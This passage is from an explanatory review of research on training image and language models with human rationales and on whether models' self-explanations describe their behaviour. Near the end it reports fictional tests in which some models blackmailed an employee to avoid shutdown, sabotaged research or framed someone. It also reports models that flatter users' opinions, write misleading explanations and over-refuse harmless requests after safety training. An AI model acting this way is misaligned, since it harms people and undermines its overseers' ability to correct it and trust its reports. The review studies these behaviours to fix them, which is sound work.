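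They then added one of three shortcuts that could indicate the class: a coloured square in the top-left corner, like a hospital tag on an X-ray; the subject of the background photograph; or a tint over the whole image, like the effect a scanner's settings might have on an entire X-ray. The shortcut matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of training images.

Each model was tested on two splits of 5,000 images. In the *familiar split*, the shortcut matched the class as often as in training. In the *random split*, it matched only 10% of the time, which is chance for ten classes. If the shortcut matched the class in 95% of training images, a model that used only the shortcut would score about 95% on the familiar split and 10% on the random one.

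The researchers compared four objectives, each added to the task loss. In the formulas, $x$ is the image, $y$ its class, $E$ the clothing mask and $\xi$ the attribution map, scaled so that its values add up to one.

| Objective | What it does | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Trains on an image $x_e$ with everything except the clothing replaced by an average colour | $\text{CrossEntropy}(f(x_e), y)$ |
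| Uncertainty | Covers the clothing to make $x_u$ and penalises a confident prediction | $\text{KL}(f(x_u), \text{uniform})$ |
| Invariance | Penalises attributions outside the clothing | $\lVert\xi\odot(1-E)\rVert_1$ |
| Alignment | Penalises differences between the attribution map and the clothing mask | $1-\cos(\xi,E)$ |

Sufficiency and uncertainty are forms of *rationale-based data augmentation*, because they use the mask to make new training images. Invariance and alignment are attribution penalties, both applied to the input gradient. For the uncertainty objective, the researchers covered the clothing with a circle so that the outline of the hidden area wouldn't reveal the item.

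They trained a convolutional network, ResNet18, from scratch and tested a pretrained vision transformer. For each objective, they tried five values of $\lambda$ and kept the one with the best accuracy on the random split. This favours every objective, because they reported the gains on the same images.

### Measuring foreground and shortcut evidence

A model can become more accurate on the random split for several reasons, so Dembinsky and colleagues also tested the clothing and the shortcut separately. They showed each model the clothing alone on a plain background, then the shortcut alone without any clothing. *Foreground preference* is the difference between the two accuracies:

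$$\Phi = A_{\text{foreground only}} - A_{\text{shortcut only}}$$

For example, a model that correctly names 60% of items from the clothing and 90% from the coloured square has a foreground preference of −30 points. If training changes these figures to 75% and 50%, the preference becomes +25 points. The individual accuracies matter as well as their difference, because a model that gets worse at using the shortcut may also get worse at using the clothing. Both accuracies fell with the uncertainty objective in some settings.

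The ordinary ResNet18 relied heavily on the coloured square. Its accuracy was higher with only the square than with only the clothing, even when the square had matched the class in just half of the training images. When the shortcut was a background or tint, the model mostly used the clothing if the shortcut was weak, and used the shortcut more as it became more reliable.

Foreground preference measures behaviour directly, but it is biased towards sufficiency. The foreground-only test images have the same form as those used in sufficiency training, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with clothing on a plain background. The random split is a useful check because its images have ordinary backgrounds.

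*Importance Mass* measures the attributions instead. It is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the clothing mask:

$$\text{IM} = \frac{\sum_{i\in E}|\xi_i|}{\sum_i|\xi_i|}$$

If 40% of the attribution falls on the clothing, the Importance Mass is 0.4. This equals one minus the invariance loss for the same attribution map, so a higher Importance Mass on the guided method shows little more than that the penalty worked. Dembinsky and colleagues also computed Importance Mass with five held-out methods. The gains carried over well to two methods that also use gradients, but were smaller and less consistent on methods that hide parts of the image, including SHAP.

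### Why changing the images worked better

The attribution penalties raised Importance Mass by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they raised accuracy on the random split by at most 1.6 points. Rationale-based data augmentation raised accuracy on the same split by up to 4.8 points on average. Most of the benefit came from sufficiency, and uncertainty rarely helped.

Gains were largest where the shortcut was strong and separate from the clothing, as with the coloured squares and the most predictive backgrounds. In those cases, foreground preference usually rose too. None of the objectives made much difference when the dataset had no shortcut. The vision transformer showed the same pattern but had less room to improve because it started out better.

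An attribution penalty leaves the shortcut in every training image, where it still helps to predict the class, so using it still lowers the task loss. The penalty restricts only the gradient at those images, and larger changes to an image may still have a large effect on the model's output. Small values of the penalty weight $\lambda$ were enough to move the attributions, and larger values had little further effect.

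Sufficiency training includes images without the square. A model that relies only on the square can't identify the clothing in them, so it must learn something about clothing to reduce the loss. It can still use the square whenever one is present, because sufficiency doesn't penalise that. This may be one reason the average gains were modest. The training Heo and colleagues proposed addresses reliance on the square more directly, since it varies the irrelevant region while keeping the label fixed.

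Better accuracy on the random split often came with lower accuracy on the familiar one, where the shortcut still helps. Ross and colleagues had warned against choosing settings by validation score in this situation.

Dembinsky and colleagues also combined all four objectives. The combination worked well in some settings with coloured squares, but it often lost more accuracy on the familiar split than the individual objectives did, and it didn't always keep their gains. They reused the best $\lambda$ for each objective without tuning the combination, so tuning may improve its results.

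### Shortcuts inside the marked region

Tints were harder to correct because they cover the clothing as well as the background. Replacing everything outside a tinted shirt removes most of the tinted pixels but leaves the shirt tinted. A model can still predict the class from the tint, and training for sufficiency even uses examples where doing so gives the right answer.

An attribution penalty has the same weakness because it allows the model to use any pixel inside the mask. A model can use the shirt's tint while its attributions fall entirely on the shirt. The penalties were more competitive with sufficiency on tints than on squares, but their improvements were still small and inconsistent.

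The X-ray developer may face a similar problem if scanner settings leave traces in the lung area of the image. A radiologist's box can't separate cloudiness caused by pneumonia from a scanner pattern in the same pixels. To separate them, the developer would need training images in which the scanner pattern varies but the disease stays the same.

### Why a faithfulness score can fall

Attributions might become less faithful even as a model starts to use better evidence. To test for this, Dembinsky and colleagues removed pixels in two orders, from highest attribution to lowest and from lowest to highest. If the attributions are faithful, the prediction should change early in the first order and late in the second.

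At step $i$, let $M_i$ be 1 if the original prediction survives removal of the most important pixels first, and 0 if it changes. Let $L_i$ be the same for removal of the least important first. The score adds up the differences between the two, with a weight $w_i$ for each of the $n$ steps:

$$\text{DDS} = \sum_i w_i\,(L_i-M_i), \qquad w_i = \left(1-\frac{i-1}{n}\right)^3$$

DDS stands for Decaying Degradation Score. The cube makes early steps count much more than late ones.

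In an invented example, an image has four parts: the coloured square, the top and bottom of a shirt, and the background. The model uses only the square, and its attributions rank the square first. Removing the parts from most to least important changes the prediction at the first step, so $M$ is 0, 0, 0, 0. Removing them in the reverse order changes it only at the last step, so $L$ is 1, 1, 1, 0. The score is $1 + 0.42 + 0.13$, about 1.55. These attributions are faithful because they correctly identify the square as the shortcut the model uses.

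Suppose that after training, the model can make its prediction from the top of the shirt, the bottom of the shirt or the square alone. Its attributions now rank the top of the shirt first, then the bottom, the square and the background. When the test removes the shirt, the square still supports the same prediction, so $M$ is 1, 1, 0, 0. $L$ is still 1, 1, 1, 0, and the score falls to 0.13. The model has improved, because it can now recognise the shirt without the square. But its attributions have shifted towards the shirt more than its behaviour has, and they give too little weight to the square.

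Something similar seems to have happened in the experiment. When squares matched the class in 95% of training images, the combined objective improved ResNet18's accuracy on the random split, its foreground preference and its Importance Mass, but DDS fell across explanation methods. When backgrounds were equally predictive, sufficiency improved accuracy on the random split and foreground preference, but DDS fell for all six explanation methods.

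Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that training had probably changed the explanations more than the behaviour. The invented example also shows that the score can fall just because a model has several pieces of evidence that are each sufficient. A model can score high while using the wrong evidence, or score lower after training without behaving any worse.

### New images with the same rule

*Machine Learning from Explanations* reports the most favourable results for training on rationales, using a method that also involves altered images. The method alternates between two training steps, which avoids combining their gradients. The first is an ordinary step that adjusts the whole network to predict the labels. The second adjusts one added layer so that the network's internal features for the full image become more like those for a version containing only the marked region.

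In one task, models learned to distinguish drawings of foxes, which have triangular heads, from drawings of cats, which have round heads. Both have rectangular bodies. The rationale marks a corner of the fox's head or part of the curve of the cat's. After training, the researchers removed the bodies from the test drawings and asked the models to classify the heads. In another task, models learned to tell whether a triangle pointed up or down, then judged the direction of pentagons cut from the middle of those triangles. Each reported accuracy is the average of 30 models trained on equal numbers of examples from both classes.

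| Training set | Test images | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Two-step method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 foxes and cats | Whole animals | 59.4% | 61.0% | 75.0% |
| 50 foxes and cats | Heads only | 58.7% | 61.6% | 77.2% |
| 1,000 foxes and cats | Whole animals | 83.7% | 81.5% | 90.3% |
| 1,000 foxes and cats | Heads only | 84.6% | 82.2% | 91.6% |
| 100 triangles | Triangles | 68.7% | 64.3% | 87.4% |
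| 100 triangles | Pentagons | 67.3% | 60.5% | 85.5% |

The improvement over labels alone is large, especially with few training images. *Machine Learning from Explanations* takes the results on new images as evidence that the models learned the suggested reasons. This is reasonable for the two-step method, since a model that relied on the bodies would have failed without them. But models trained on labels alone also kept nearly all their accuracy, so these tests don't show a difference in what the two groups relied on. Most of the two-step method's advantage on new images was already present on ordinary test images.

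The paper also reports that, with 50 foxes and cats, pairs of models trained by the two-step method gave the same answer 92.7% of the time, compared with 56.0% for pairs trained on labels alone. This shows that rationales made the learned rule more consistent, but not that the rule was the intended one. If models with 75% accuracy made independent mistakes, they would agree only about 63% of the time, so the two-step models must have shared many of their mistakes.

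A test with planted shortcuts is more informative about reliance. The researchers added a square to the top-left corner of every fox image and the top-right corner of every cat image in training, then tested on images without squares. With 1,000 training images, the two-step method reached 72.8%, against 60.1% for labels alone and 60.5% for the gradient penalty. The rationales clearly helped, but the two-step method had reached 90.3% when the training images had no squares, so the shortcut still lowered its score by 17.5 points.

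The shortcut lowered the accuracy of models trained on labels alone by 23.6 points. On 100 triangles, accuracy fell by 9.0 points with the two-step method and 8.1 with labels alone, but the label-only models were already close to guessing, so their accuracy had less room to fall. The photographs of two similar bird species are less informative. Planted squares barely changed the accuracy of models trained on labels alone, so there was little reliance on the squares to correct.

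These tests come close to measuring reliance, but they compare models trained on different images. The researchers could have measured how much a particular model used the square by moving it within each test image and counting the predictions that changed. They also searched over learning rates for their own method but tuned the alternatives less, which may have enlarged its advantage. *Machine Learning from Explanations* acknowledges that the method can't make a model use only the right reasons.

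### Masks that the model learns

Human highlights are expensive, so *From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to draw masks instead. The method, ALIGN, alternates between training the two networks. The masking network learns to keep the part of an image that makes the classifier confident in the correct label and to remove the rest. The classifier then learns to predict the label while matching its attributions to the mask.

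If $f_y$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label and $M$ is the mask, the masking network tries to bring this difference close to 1:

$$f_y(x\odot M)-f_y(x\odot(1-M))$$

Further penalties keep the mask small and smooth. This objective does not distinguish an animal from a background that predicts it. If one species appears mainly in front of one camera, a distinctive rock at that location could also satisfy the objective. ALIGN can therefore show whether attribution guidance is useful, but not whether a model learns a person's reasons.

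Hong and colleagues trained models on one source of images and tested them on others. On VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs, ALIGN had the highest accuracy in 8 of the 12 pairs of training and test sources. After training on the LabelMe collection, for example, it scored 96.6% on Caltech101, while the next best method scored 91.9%. On Terra Incognita, which has photographs of animals from four camera locations, ALIGN had the highest accuracy in only 1 of 12 pairs, though it had the highest AUC in 6. The Terra Incognita results are more relevant to the X-ray developer, because moving to a new hospital is more like changing camera locations than changing photo collections.

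A comparison of masks raises the same doubt as the random highlights. Accuracy on the VOC2007 collection was 86.91% with the learned mask and 86.90% when the brightness of each pixel replaced it, even though brightness isn't a reason to call something a dog or a car. On the other three VLCS collections, the learned masks did better by up to 2.4 points.

To evaluate the explanations, Hong and colleagues kept or removed the regions with high attributions and measured the change in the model's confidence. These tests change the input, so they provide some evidence about whether the marked regions matter. But the regions came from Grad-CAM, the same attribution method that ALIGN guided during training. On VOC2007, Mixup, which blends training images and uses no masks, scored better than ALIGN on both tests.

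The researchers also blurred everything outside the learned masks and tested the classifiers again. On VOC2007, an ordinary model's accuracy was 85.4% on the normal images and 85.9% on the blurred ones, while ALIGN's was 86.9% and 86.8%. Neither model seems to have depended much on the details that the blur removed. The test therefore gives no sign that ALIGN reduced reliance on the background, although blurring may have left enough of it for either model to use.

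## Do models that write explanations behave as the explanations say?

Attention weights and gradients are numbers computed from a model, but a language model can also write a reason for its answer, such as "pneumonia, because the lower right lung is cloudy". *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) notes that earlier studies suggested people find such self-explanations convincing, but left it unclear whether they describe the model's behaviour accurately. A developer might train a model to write the reasons that people give or to describe its own behaviour, and the model can learn to do either without the other.

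### A human reason and an accurate reason

Suppose an X-ray model uses only the hospital tag and diagnoses pneumonia whenever the tag comes from Mount Sinai. If a developer trains it on radiologists' written reasons and the tag still determines its diagnosis, it may write "because the lower right lung is cloudy". A radiologist would give the same reason, but it doesn't explain the model's diagnosis, which would change if someone swapped the tag but not if they edited the image to clear the lung.

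Another developer trains the same model to report how it responds to altered images. The model now writes "because the image has a Mount Sinai tag". This accurately describes the model's behaviour, but no radiologist would accept it as a reason for the diagnosis.

A developer can train a model to write human explanations using only text collected from people, without checking what the model does. To train it to explain its own answers accurately, the developer has to run the model on changed inputs and record its answers. Training on human explanations therefore makes the model's explanations accurate only if learning to write them also changes how the model decides.

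### Can learning to write reasons change a model's decisions?

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, found a clear case in which it did. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour to earn more reward, to train agents in a simulated room to pick the odd one out from a group of objects. In the training rooms for one experiment, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn full reward by using any of the three. In the test rooms, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture, so the agent's choice showed which feature it had learned to use.

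During training, some agents also had to predict sentences about the objects and their own choices. A program generated the sentences, which mentioned only one feature, such as shape. Agents that predicted no sentences tended to choose by colour, the easiest feature. Those that predicted sentences about one feature chose by it more than 85% of the time, although doing so earned no more reward than choosing by either of the other two.

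The correct object always had a unique colour, shape and texture, but these features were combined differently from one episode to the next. To predict the word "triangle", an agent had to represent shape separately from colour. The part of the network that chose actions used the same internal representation as the part that wrote sentences, which probably explains why the sentences affected the choices.

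Hase and Bansal had found no such effect when their training data contained a causal feature and an irrelevant one that always agreed. They gave their model explanations as inputs, whereas Lampinen and colleagues made the agents predict them and found that this worked better than giving them as inputs. That may partly explain the different results. The agents' result is limited because there were only three training runs per condition and no person wrote the sentences. The agents also learned whichever feature the sentences mentioned, so sentences about an irrelevant feature would presumably have taught them to use it.

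Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the effect of training models on explanations written by people. (This is a different Ross from the one who proposed the gradient penalty.) The researchers trained six language models, with 140 million to 774 million parameters, to judge how two sentences relate. One version of each model learned only the labels, and another also learned to write the human explanation from e-SNLI after giving its label. They used between 1,000 and 100,000 training examples.

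To measure how much models relied on shortcuts, the researchers looked for words that predicted a label in the training data. "Sleeping", for instance, usually appeared in pairs of sentences that contradicted each other. They collected 333 test pairs in which such words appeared with a different label, so that a model relying on the words alone would get them wrong.

With 1,000 training examples, writing explanations raised GPT2-medium's accuracy on these hard pairs by 3.6 points, from a baseline of 47.6%. With 50,000 examples, it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, from 73.2%. BART-base gained 1.4 points with 1,000 examples and lost 4.5 with 10,000. Not every model gained with few examples and lost with more. T5-base lost 2.9 points with only 2,500 examples, while GPT2-large gained 2.1 to 3.4 points at every training size on HANS, a separate test of shortcuts based on sentence structure. Within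 each family, larger models benefited more.

These models wrote the label before the explanation, so the explanation couldn't influence the label it accompanied. As with the agents, training on explanations could affect the labels only by changing the model's parameters. For most of the models, this training helped when labelled examples were scarce, but made no difference or did harm when they were plentiful.

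Language models have since become far larger and can write explanations on request. Much of the research has moved from whether explanations improve a model's answers to whether they are accurate. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that their accuracy depended heavily on the model and the dataset. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that self-explanations remain questionable and that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit them. One reason it gives is that a model can produce different answers and explanations when run twice on the same input.

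### Predicting the model's next answer

Researchers increasingly test explanations for simulatability, that is, by whether they help an observer predict the model's output on other inputs. The observer can be a person or a language model. The usual test has two phases:

1. The observer sees a question, the model's answer and a changed version of the question, and predicts the model's answer to the changed version.
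2. The observer also sees the model's explanation of its original answer, and predicts again.

The researchers then run the model on the changed question and score both predictions. If $A_{\text{without}}$ and $A_{\text{with}}$ are the shares of correct predictions in the two phases, the value of the explanation is

$$\text{gain} = A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}$$

An observer who already predicts well has little room to improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

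$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

In an invented example, researchers take 100 X-rays that a model has diagnosed as pneumonia. They edit 50 to make the lungs look clear and swap the hospital tag in the other 50. A model that uses the lungs changes its diagnosis only when the lungs are clear, and a model that uses the tag changes it only when the tag is different. Without an explanation, an observer predicts what a lung-based model would do on 80 of the images, and so is right 80% of the time for the lung model and 20% for the tag model. With an explanation, the observer always predicts the behaviour it describes.

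| Evidence the model uses | Reason it writes | Correct without the reason | Correct with it | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | Cloudy lung | 80% | 100% | +20 points | 1 |
| Tag | Mount Sinai tag | 20% | 100% | +80 points | 1 |
| Tag | Cloudy lung | 20% | 0% | −20 points | −0.25 |

The human reason has a negative value when it does not accurately describe the model. The two accurate reasons have the same normalised gain, although one describes a sensible diagnosis and the other a shortcut.

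The result also depends on how the researchers change the questions. If they had cleared the lungs and swapped the tag in the same images, the tag model would have changed its diagnosis every time. The false reason about the cloudy lung also predicts this, so it would have scored as well as the true one.

### How much explanations helped observers in 2026

Several studies in 2026 applied this test to language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) used yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Hong and Roth changed each question in seven ways, using either a language model or a fixed rule, such as replacing "all" with "some". GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3 wrote the explanations, and the observers were a weaker and a stronger language model.

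Explanations raised the weaker observer's accuracy by about 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the stronger observer's by about 0.15. The stronger observer had less to gain because it already predicted better without explanations. On one type of changed question, its accuracy without explanations was 0.627, compared with 0.405 for the weaker observer. The weaker observer's score is below chance for yes-or-no questions, possibly because the observers could decline to guess. Some of the gain may therefore come from guessing more often rather than more accurately.

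Hong and Roth also asked people to predict GPT-4's answers, using 50 questions with seven changed versions of each. Explanations improved people's predictions too. This matters for the developer of the X-ray classifier because radiologists, rather than language models, will read its explanations.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared written reasons with attributions turned into sentences. Three smaller models answered questions about a passage, and GPT-5-mini tried to predict their answers to another question about the same passage. The table gives the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points, across the three models.

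| Explanation | Gain |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The sentence with the highest attribution | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| That sentence plus its most important words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Reason written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Top attribution rewritten fluently by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most important words alone | −1.1 to 0.6 |

A fluent rewrite of an attribution helped much less than a template that quoted the most important sentence, so readable explanations weren't necessarily informative. Reasons written after the answer did far worse than step-by-step reasoning, although the two were about equally useful in the January study. The studies' results may differ because their tests did. In January the second question was an altered version of the first, but in June it was another question about the same passage, and a short reason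 for one answer may reveal little about another.

Step-by-step reasoning may have helped mainly because it contained information about the passage. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The observer had predicted that the model would give a founding date for the Eastern office, but after reading the reasoning it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. To see how much of the benefit was specific to one model, Hong and Roth gave the observer one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model's answers. Llama's reasoning produced a gain of 24.0 points in predicting Llama's own answers and an average gain of 18.2 points in predicting other models' answers, so about three quarters of the gain wasn't specific to Llama.

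### The positive case

Mayne and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests, on 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short descriptions, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave a company. The test used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. For most datasets, the changed question in each pair described another real record that differed from the original in at most two features, such as the patient's age. Five language models, some of them among the 18, served as observers.

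Explanations from every model improved the predictions, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. The normalised gain, which is the improvement as a share of what perfect predictions would have given, was between 11% and 36.5%. Even a perfect explanation couldn't have brought it to 100%, because the models didn't always answer the same question in the same way. For Qwen3-32B, the normalised gain was 35.6%, while an observer who always predicted the model's most likely answer would have reached 77.8%. This randomness in the models' answers accounts for some of the remaining errors, but not most of them.

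A sensible explanation might help an observer even if it contained nothing specific to the model. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The replacements helped slightly less, with the normalised gain falling from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The figures support this, but another model's explanation still provided about 90% of the benefit. Most of what the observers learned was apparently why a capable model might give that answer.

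Although explanations improved predictions on average, between 5% and 15% of them, depending on the model, were so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one example, a car must either continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A person might well give the same principle, but anyone applying it to the second case would expect the model to continue again. Explanations were least useful on moral dilemmas like this one, with a normalised gain of 6.0%, and most useful on diabetes diagnoses, with 42.8%.

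### Trained explanations that mislead good observers

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues reported much less encouraging results for models they had trained to explain themselves. They first looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations. An investigating language model then edited the prompts, collected new responses and measured how often the behaviour still occurred.

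In one investigation, 26 of 30 responses from the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a function in a short program, `randomNum(max, min)`, would produce. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses contained the error. The names "max" and "min" had apparently misled the model.

The researchers used thousands of such investigations to train two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to explain their own behaviour. The target text was a report of what the investigator had found, not a reason a person would give. To test the explanations on new investigations, the researchers had five observers of different strengths predict whether a particular edit would change the model's behaviour.

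Before training, the models' explanations did not help observers. After training, they helped the weakest observers but made the strongest ones less accurate. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the drop to confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Strong observers could already predict well from the conversation alone, so wrong explanations could lower their accuracy more.

Another of their tests shows what may have gone wrong. Users described a personal conflict and said who they thought was at fault, and the model agreed with them. The researchers had measured whether the model would have reached the same verdict without the user's opinion. After training on open explanations, the smaller model cited the user's opinion in 84% of cases where the opinion had changed the verdict and in 82% of cases where it had not. The model had learned to write the kind of explanation that the training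 data contained, but wrote it almost as often when it was false as when it was true.

A narrower form of training worked better. The researchers trained another copy of the same model to answer only yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change its behaviour. On the same kind of conflict, this copy answered yes in 82% of cases where the opinion had mattered and in 9% of cases where it hadn't. A question about one specific edit is easier than an open question, because the model doesn't have to come up with the possible cause itself.

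These results don't necessarily contradict the positive case. Mayne and colleagues tested judgements about short records with a few features, whereas Karvonen and colleagues selected behaviour because it was surprising. A written reason may be a useful guide to routine decisions but a poor guide to the strange mistakes that a developer investigating a failure needs to understand.

The two studies also differ on whether models have special knowledge of themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and trained a second model on the same data. The second model predicted the first model's behaviour just as well as the first model did. In the study with the positive result, the outside models had no such training. Both results could be right if a model starts with a small advantage in predicting itself, and another model can match it after training on enough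 examples.

### Training for consistency

If an explanation doesn't match a model's behaviour, a developer can change either one. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, built a training method around this choice. They ask a language model a general question, such as how it handles requests that involve discrimination. Separately, they give it a specific request of that kind. A scoring procedure checks whether the general answer fits the specific response, and reinforcement learning increases the agreement. The loss is

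$$L = \lambda L_{\text{behaviour}} + (1-\lambda)L_{\text{explanation}}$$

Training changes only the explanations when $\lambda = 0$, only the behaviour when $\lambda = 1$, and both when $\lambda = 0.5$.

They first tested explanation training where they could measure the truth exactly. A model learned to imitate 100 biased coins, each with a name and its own probability of heads. For 50 coins, it also learned to state the probability. For another 40, the consistency training rewarded stated probabilities that fitted the model's own sequences of heads and tails, without giving it the correct probabilities. On the remaining 10 coins, the $R^2$ between the stated probabilities and the model's actual flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. A model that had learned the correct probabilities for all 90 other coins scored about the same, 0.62.

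The researchers then applied the method to safety rules, using Llama-3.1-8B. A second language model read each rule and predicted whether Llama would refuse requests near the boundary between harmful and harmless. In a separate test, the second model wrote requests that Llama should refuse under the rule, and the researchers counted how many it refused. They also measured how often harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, succeeded.

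| Training | Normalised gain from reading the rule | Refused when the rule implied refusal | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.09 | 36% | 15% |
| Explanation only | 0.81 | 92% | Below 15% |
| Behaviour only | −0.29 | 62% | 0.5% |
| Both | 0.66 | 91% | 3.5% |

Explanation training made the rules much more informative. Behaviour training made the model safer but increased its refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%. The model's rules were still vague and didn't help the observer predict its responses. A developer who wants both safety and accurate explanations would probably choose the mixed version, which gives up a little of each.

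Rewarding consistency alone can lead to useless solutions. For example, a model is perfectly consistent if its stated rule is to refuse every request and it does so. Pres and colleagues found that models often converged on the rule "be safe", which fits almost any response if the model decides what counts as safe. They therefore asked for rules that specify what the model will and won't produce, and penalised refusals that the rule didn't require. They also had several judges with different ethical views score each response, so that a vague rule would produce disagreement.

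The training requests must also include both requests the model refuses and requests it complies with. Qwen3-8B complied with so many requests that there were few refusals for its rules to explain. The researchers didn't test the rules on requests designed to break them, so a rule that predicts ordinary refusals may still fail on such requests.

### Explanations that follow a change in behaviour

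To train a model to describe itself, a developer first measures the model's behaviour and then trains it on the results. This training can also change the behaviour, so the model may learn an accurate description of an earlier version of itself.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that this need not happen. They asked models how their answers would change if part of the prompt, such as a hint that the answer was A, were missing. The training labels came from the original model and stayed fixed. A second loss term discouraged the model from changing its behaviour but didn't prevent every change.

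In cases where the trained model behaved differently from the original, its explanations fitted its own current behaviour 79% of the time for hints in multiple-choice questions, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. The researchers call this *introspective coupling*. If the trained model had only memorised its labels, its explanations would have fitted the original model's behaviour. Without the part of the loss that kept behaviour stable, the explanations fitted the original model better.

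Coupling occurred when at least about 70% of the labels agreed with the model's behaviour at that point in training, and disappeared at 60%. It even occurred when all the labels came from a different model, Llama, whose labels agreed with Qwen's own on only 53% of examples, though accuracy was then 69% instead of 88%.

To look for a cause, Guo and colleagues copied parts of the network's internal activity from one question to another. When this changed the model's answer, it usually changed the explanation in the same direction. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model without coupling. This suggests that the explanation had come to depend on much of the same internal computation as the answer.

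The model's explanations also reflected new behaviour. While it was learning to explain its responses to hints in ordinary questions, the researchers taught it answers to nonsense questions with invented words. It never saw explanations of these answers, but 90.5% of those it wrote were correct. In other tests, training on ordinary conversations and on unusually warm responses changed how the model reacted to hints, and its explanations changed too. A developer might use such explanations to notice that new training has made a model more inclined to agree with users.

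However, the new training ran at the same time as the explanation training, so the experiments don't show that the explanations would stay accurate if developers trained the model further afterwards, as they often do. Each model also learned to explain only one kind of cue. The weak results for open explanations in the August study give reason to doubt that coupling will extend easily to questions where nobody has pointed out the possible cause.

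### Consistent behaviour that no person would choose

None of these methods compares the model's behaviour with a person's. Explanation training changes the model's description to match what it already does, while behaviour training changes what the model does to match a rule it wrote itself. Training on human explanations instead uses documents in which people give the reasons for a rule.

Pres and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". If the model states this rule accurately, an observer can predict every refusal. But the model would still help with a poison and refuse to explain how to make a bath bomb, which no sensible person would do. A developer could learn from the explanation that the rule needs fixing, but its accuracy isn't evidence that the rule is good.

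A model's real reasons can also be strange ones that people wouldn't think to ask about. Karvonen and colleagues describe a prompt that asked Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its written reasoning mentioned, as a person might, that the show had been a big hit. But when the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. A more accurate explanation would have been that the show came first. Training the model to write that would make it easier to predict, but it would still choose shows by their position.

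## Teaching language models the reasons behind their rules

A model that refuses every request containing the word "bomb" has learned a rule but not its purpose, which is to keep people from getting hurt. Consistency training can't teach that purpose. Some developers therefore train language models on text that explains why a rule exists, and expect them to extend the rule to situations nobody demonstrated.

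A stated reason, like the radiologist's mark, can indicate which rule the developer meant when several rules fit the correct actions. But values may be too vague to settle what a model should do in an unfamiliar situation. If so, the developer would do better to write more rules and make them more specific.

### Identical demonstrations, different reasons

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on specifications that differed only in the reasons for the preferences they listed. Both copies had already finished *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. In an extra stage called *midtraining*, each copy learned from synthetic documents about its own specification. Both specifications listed the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one justified them by the value of affordable,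 accessible things and the other by a preference for American culture. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

The first copy then preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Both copies had the same fine-tuning data, so the documents must have caused the difference. The documents alone had a weaker effect than the documents and the cheese conversations together.

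This is good evidence that documents can determine which of two values a model learns when the demonstrations fit both. It is weaker evidence that a model works out new behaviour from a reason, because documents about a model that likes affordable things might teach a general liking for them without the model using that value to interpret its cheese preferences.

### Correct actions with and without ethical reasoning

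Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tested the idea on more serious behaviour. In 2025 it reported that models from several developers sometimes seriously misbehaved in fictional tests. In one test, a model working as an email agent learns that an employee is about to shut it down and finds evidence of his affair in the emails. Some models blackmailed him.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct this. The paper traces the problem mainly to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools. In situations that this training didn't cover, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about badly behaved AI. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a test of research sabotage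 when the scenario gave it a name other than Claude.

The researchers first generated dilemmas similar to the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well, and trained Sonnet 4 on them. The transcripts contained about 30 million *tokens*, the word fragments that language models process. The average rate of misconduct across the three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

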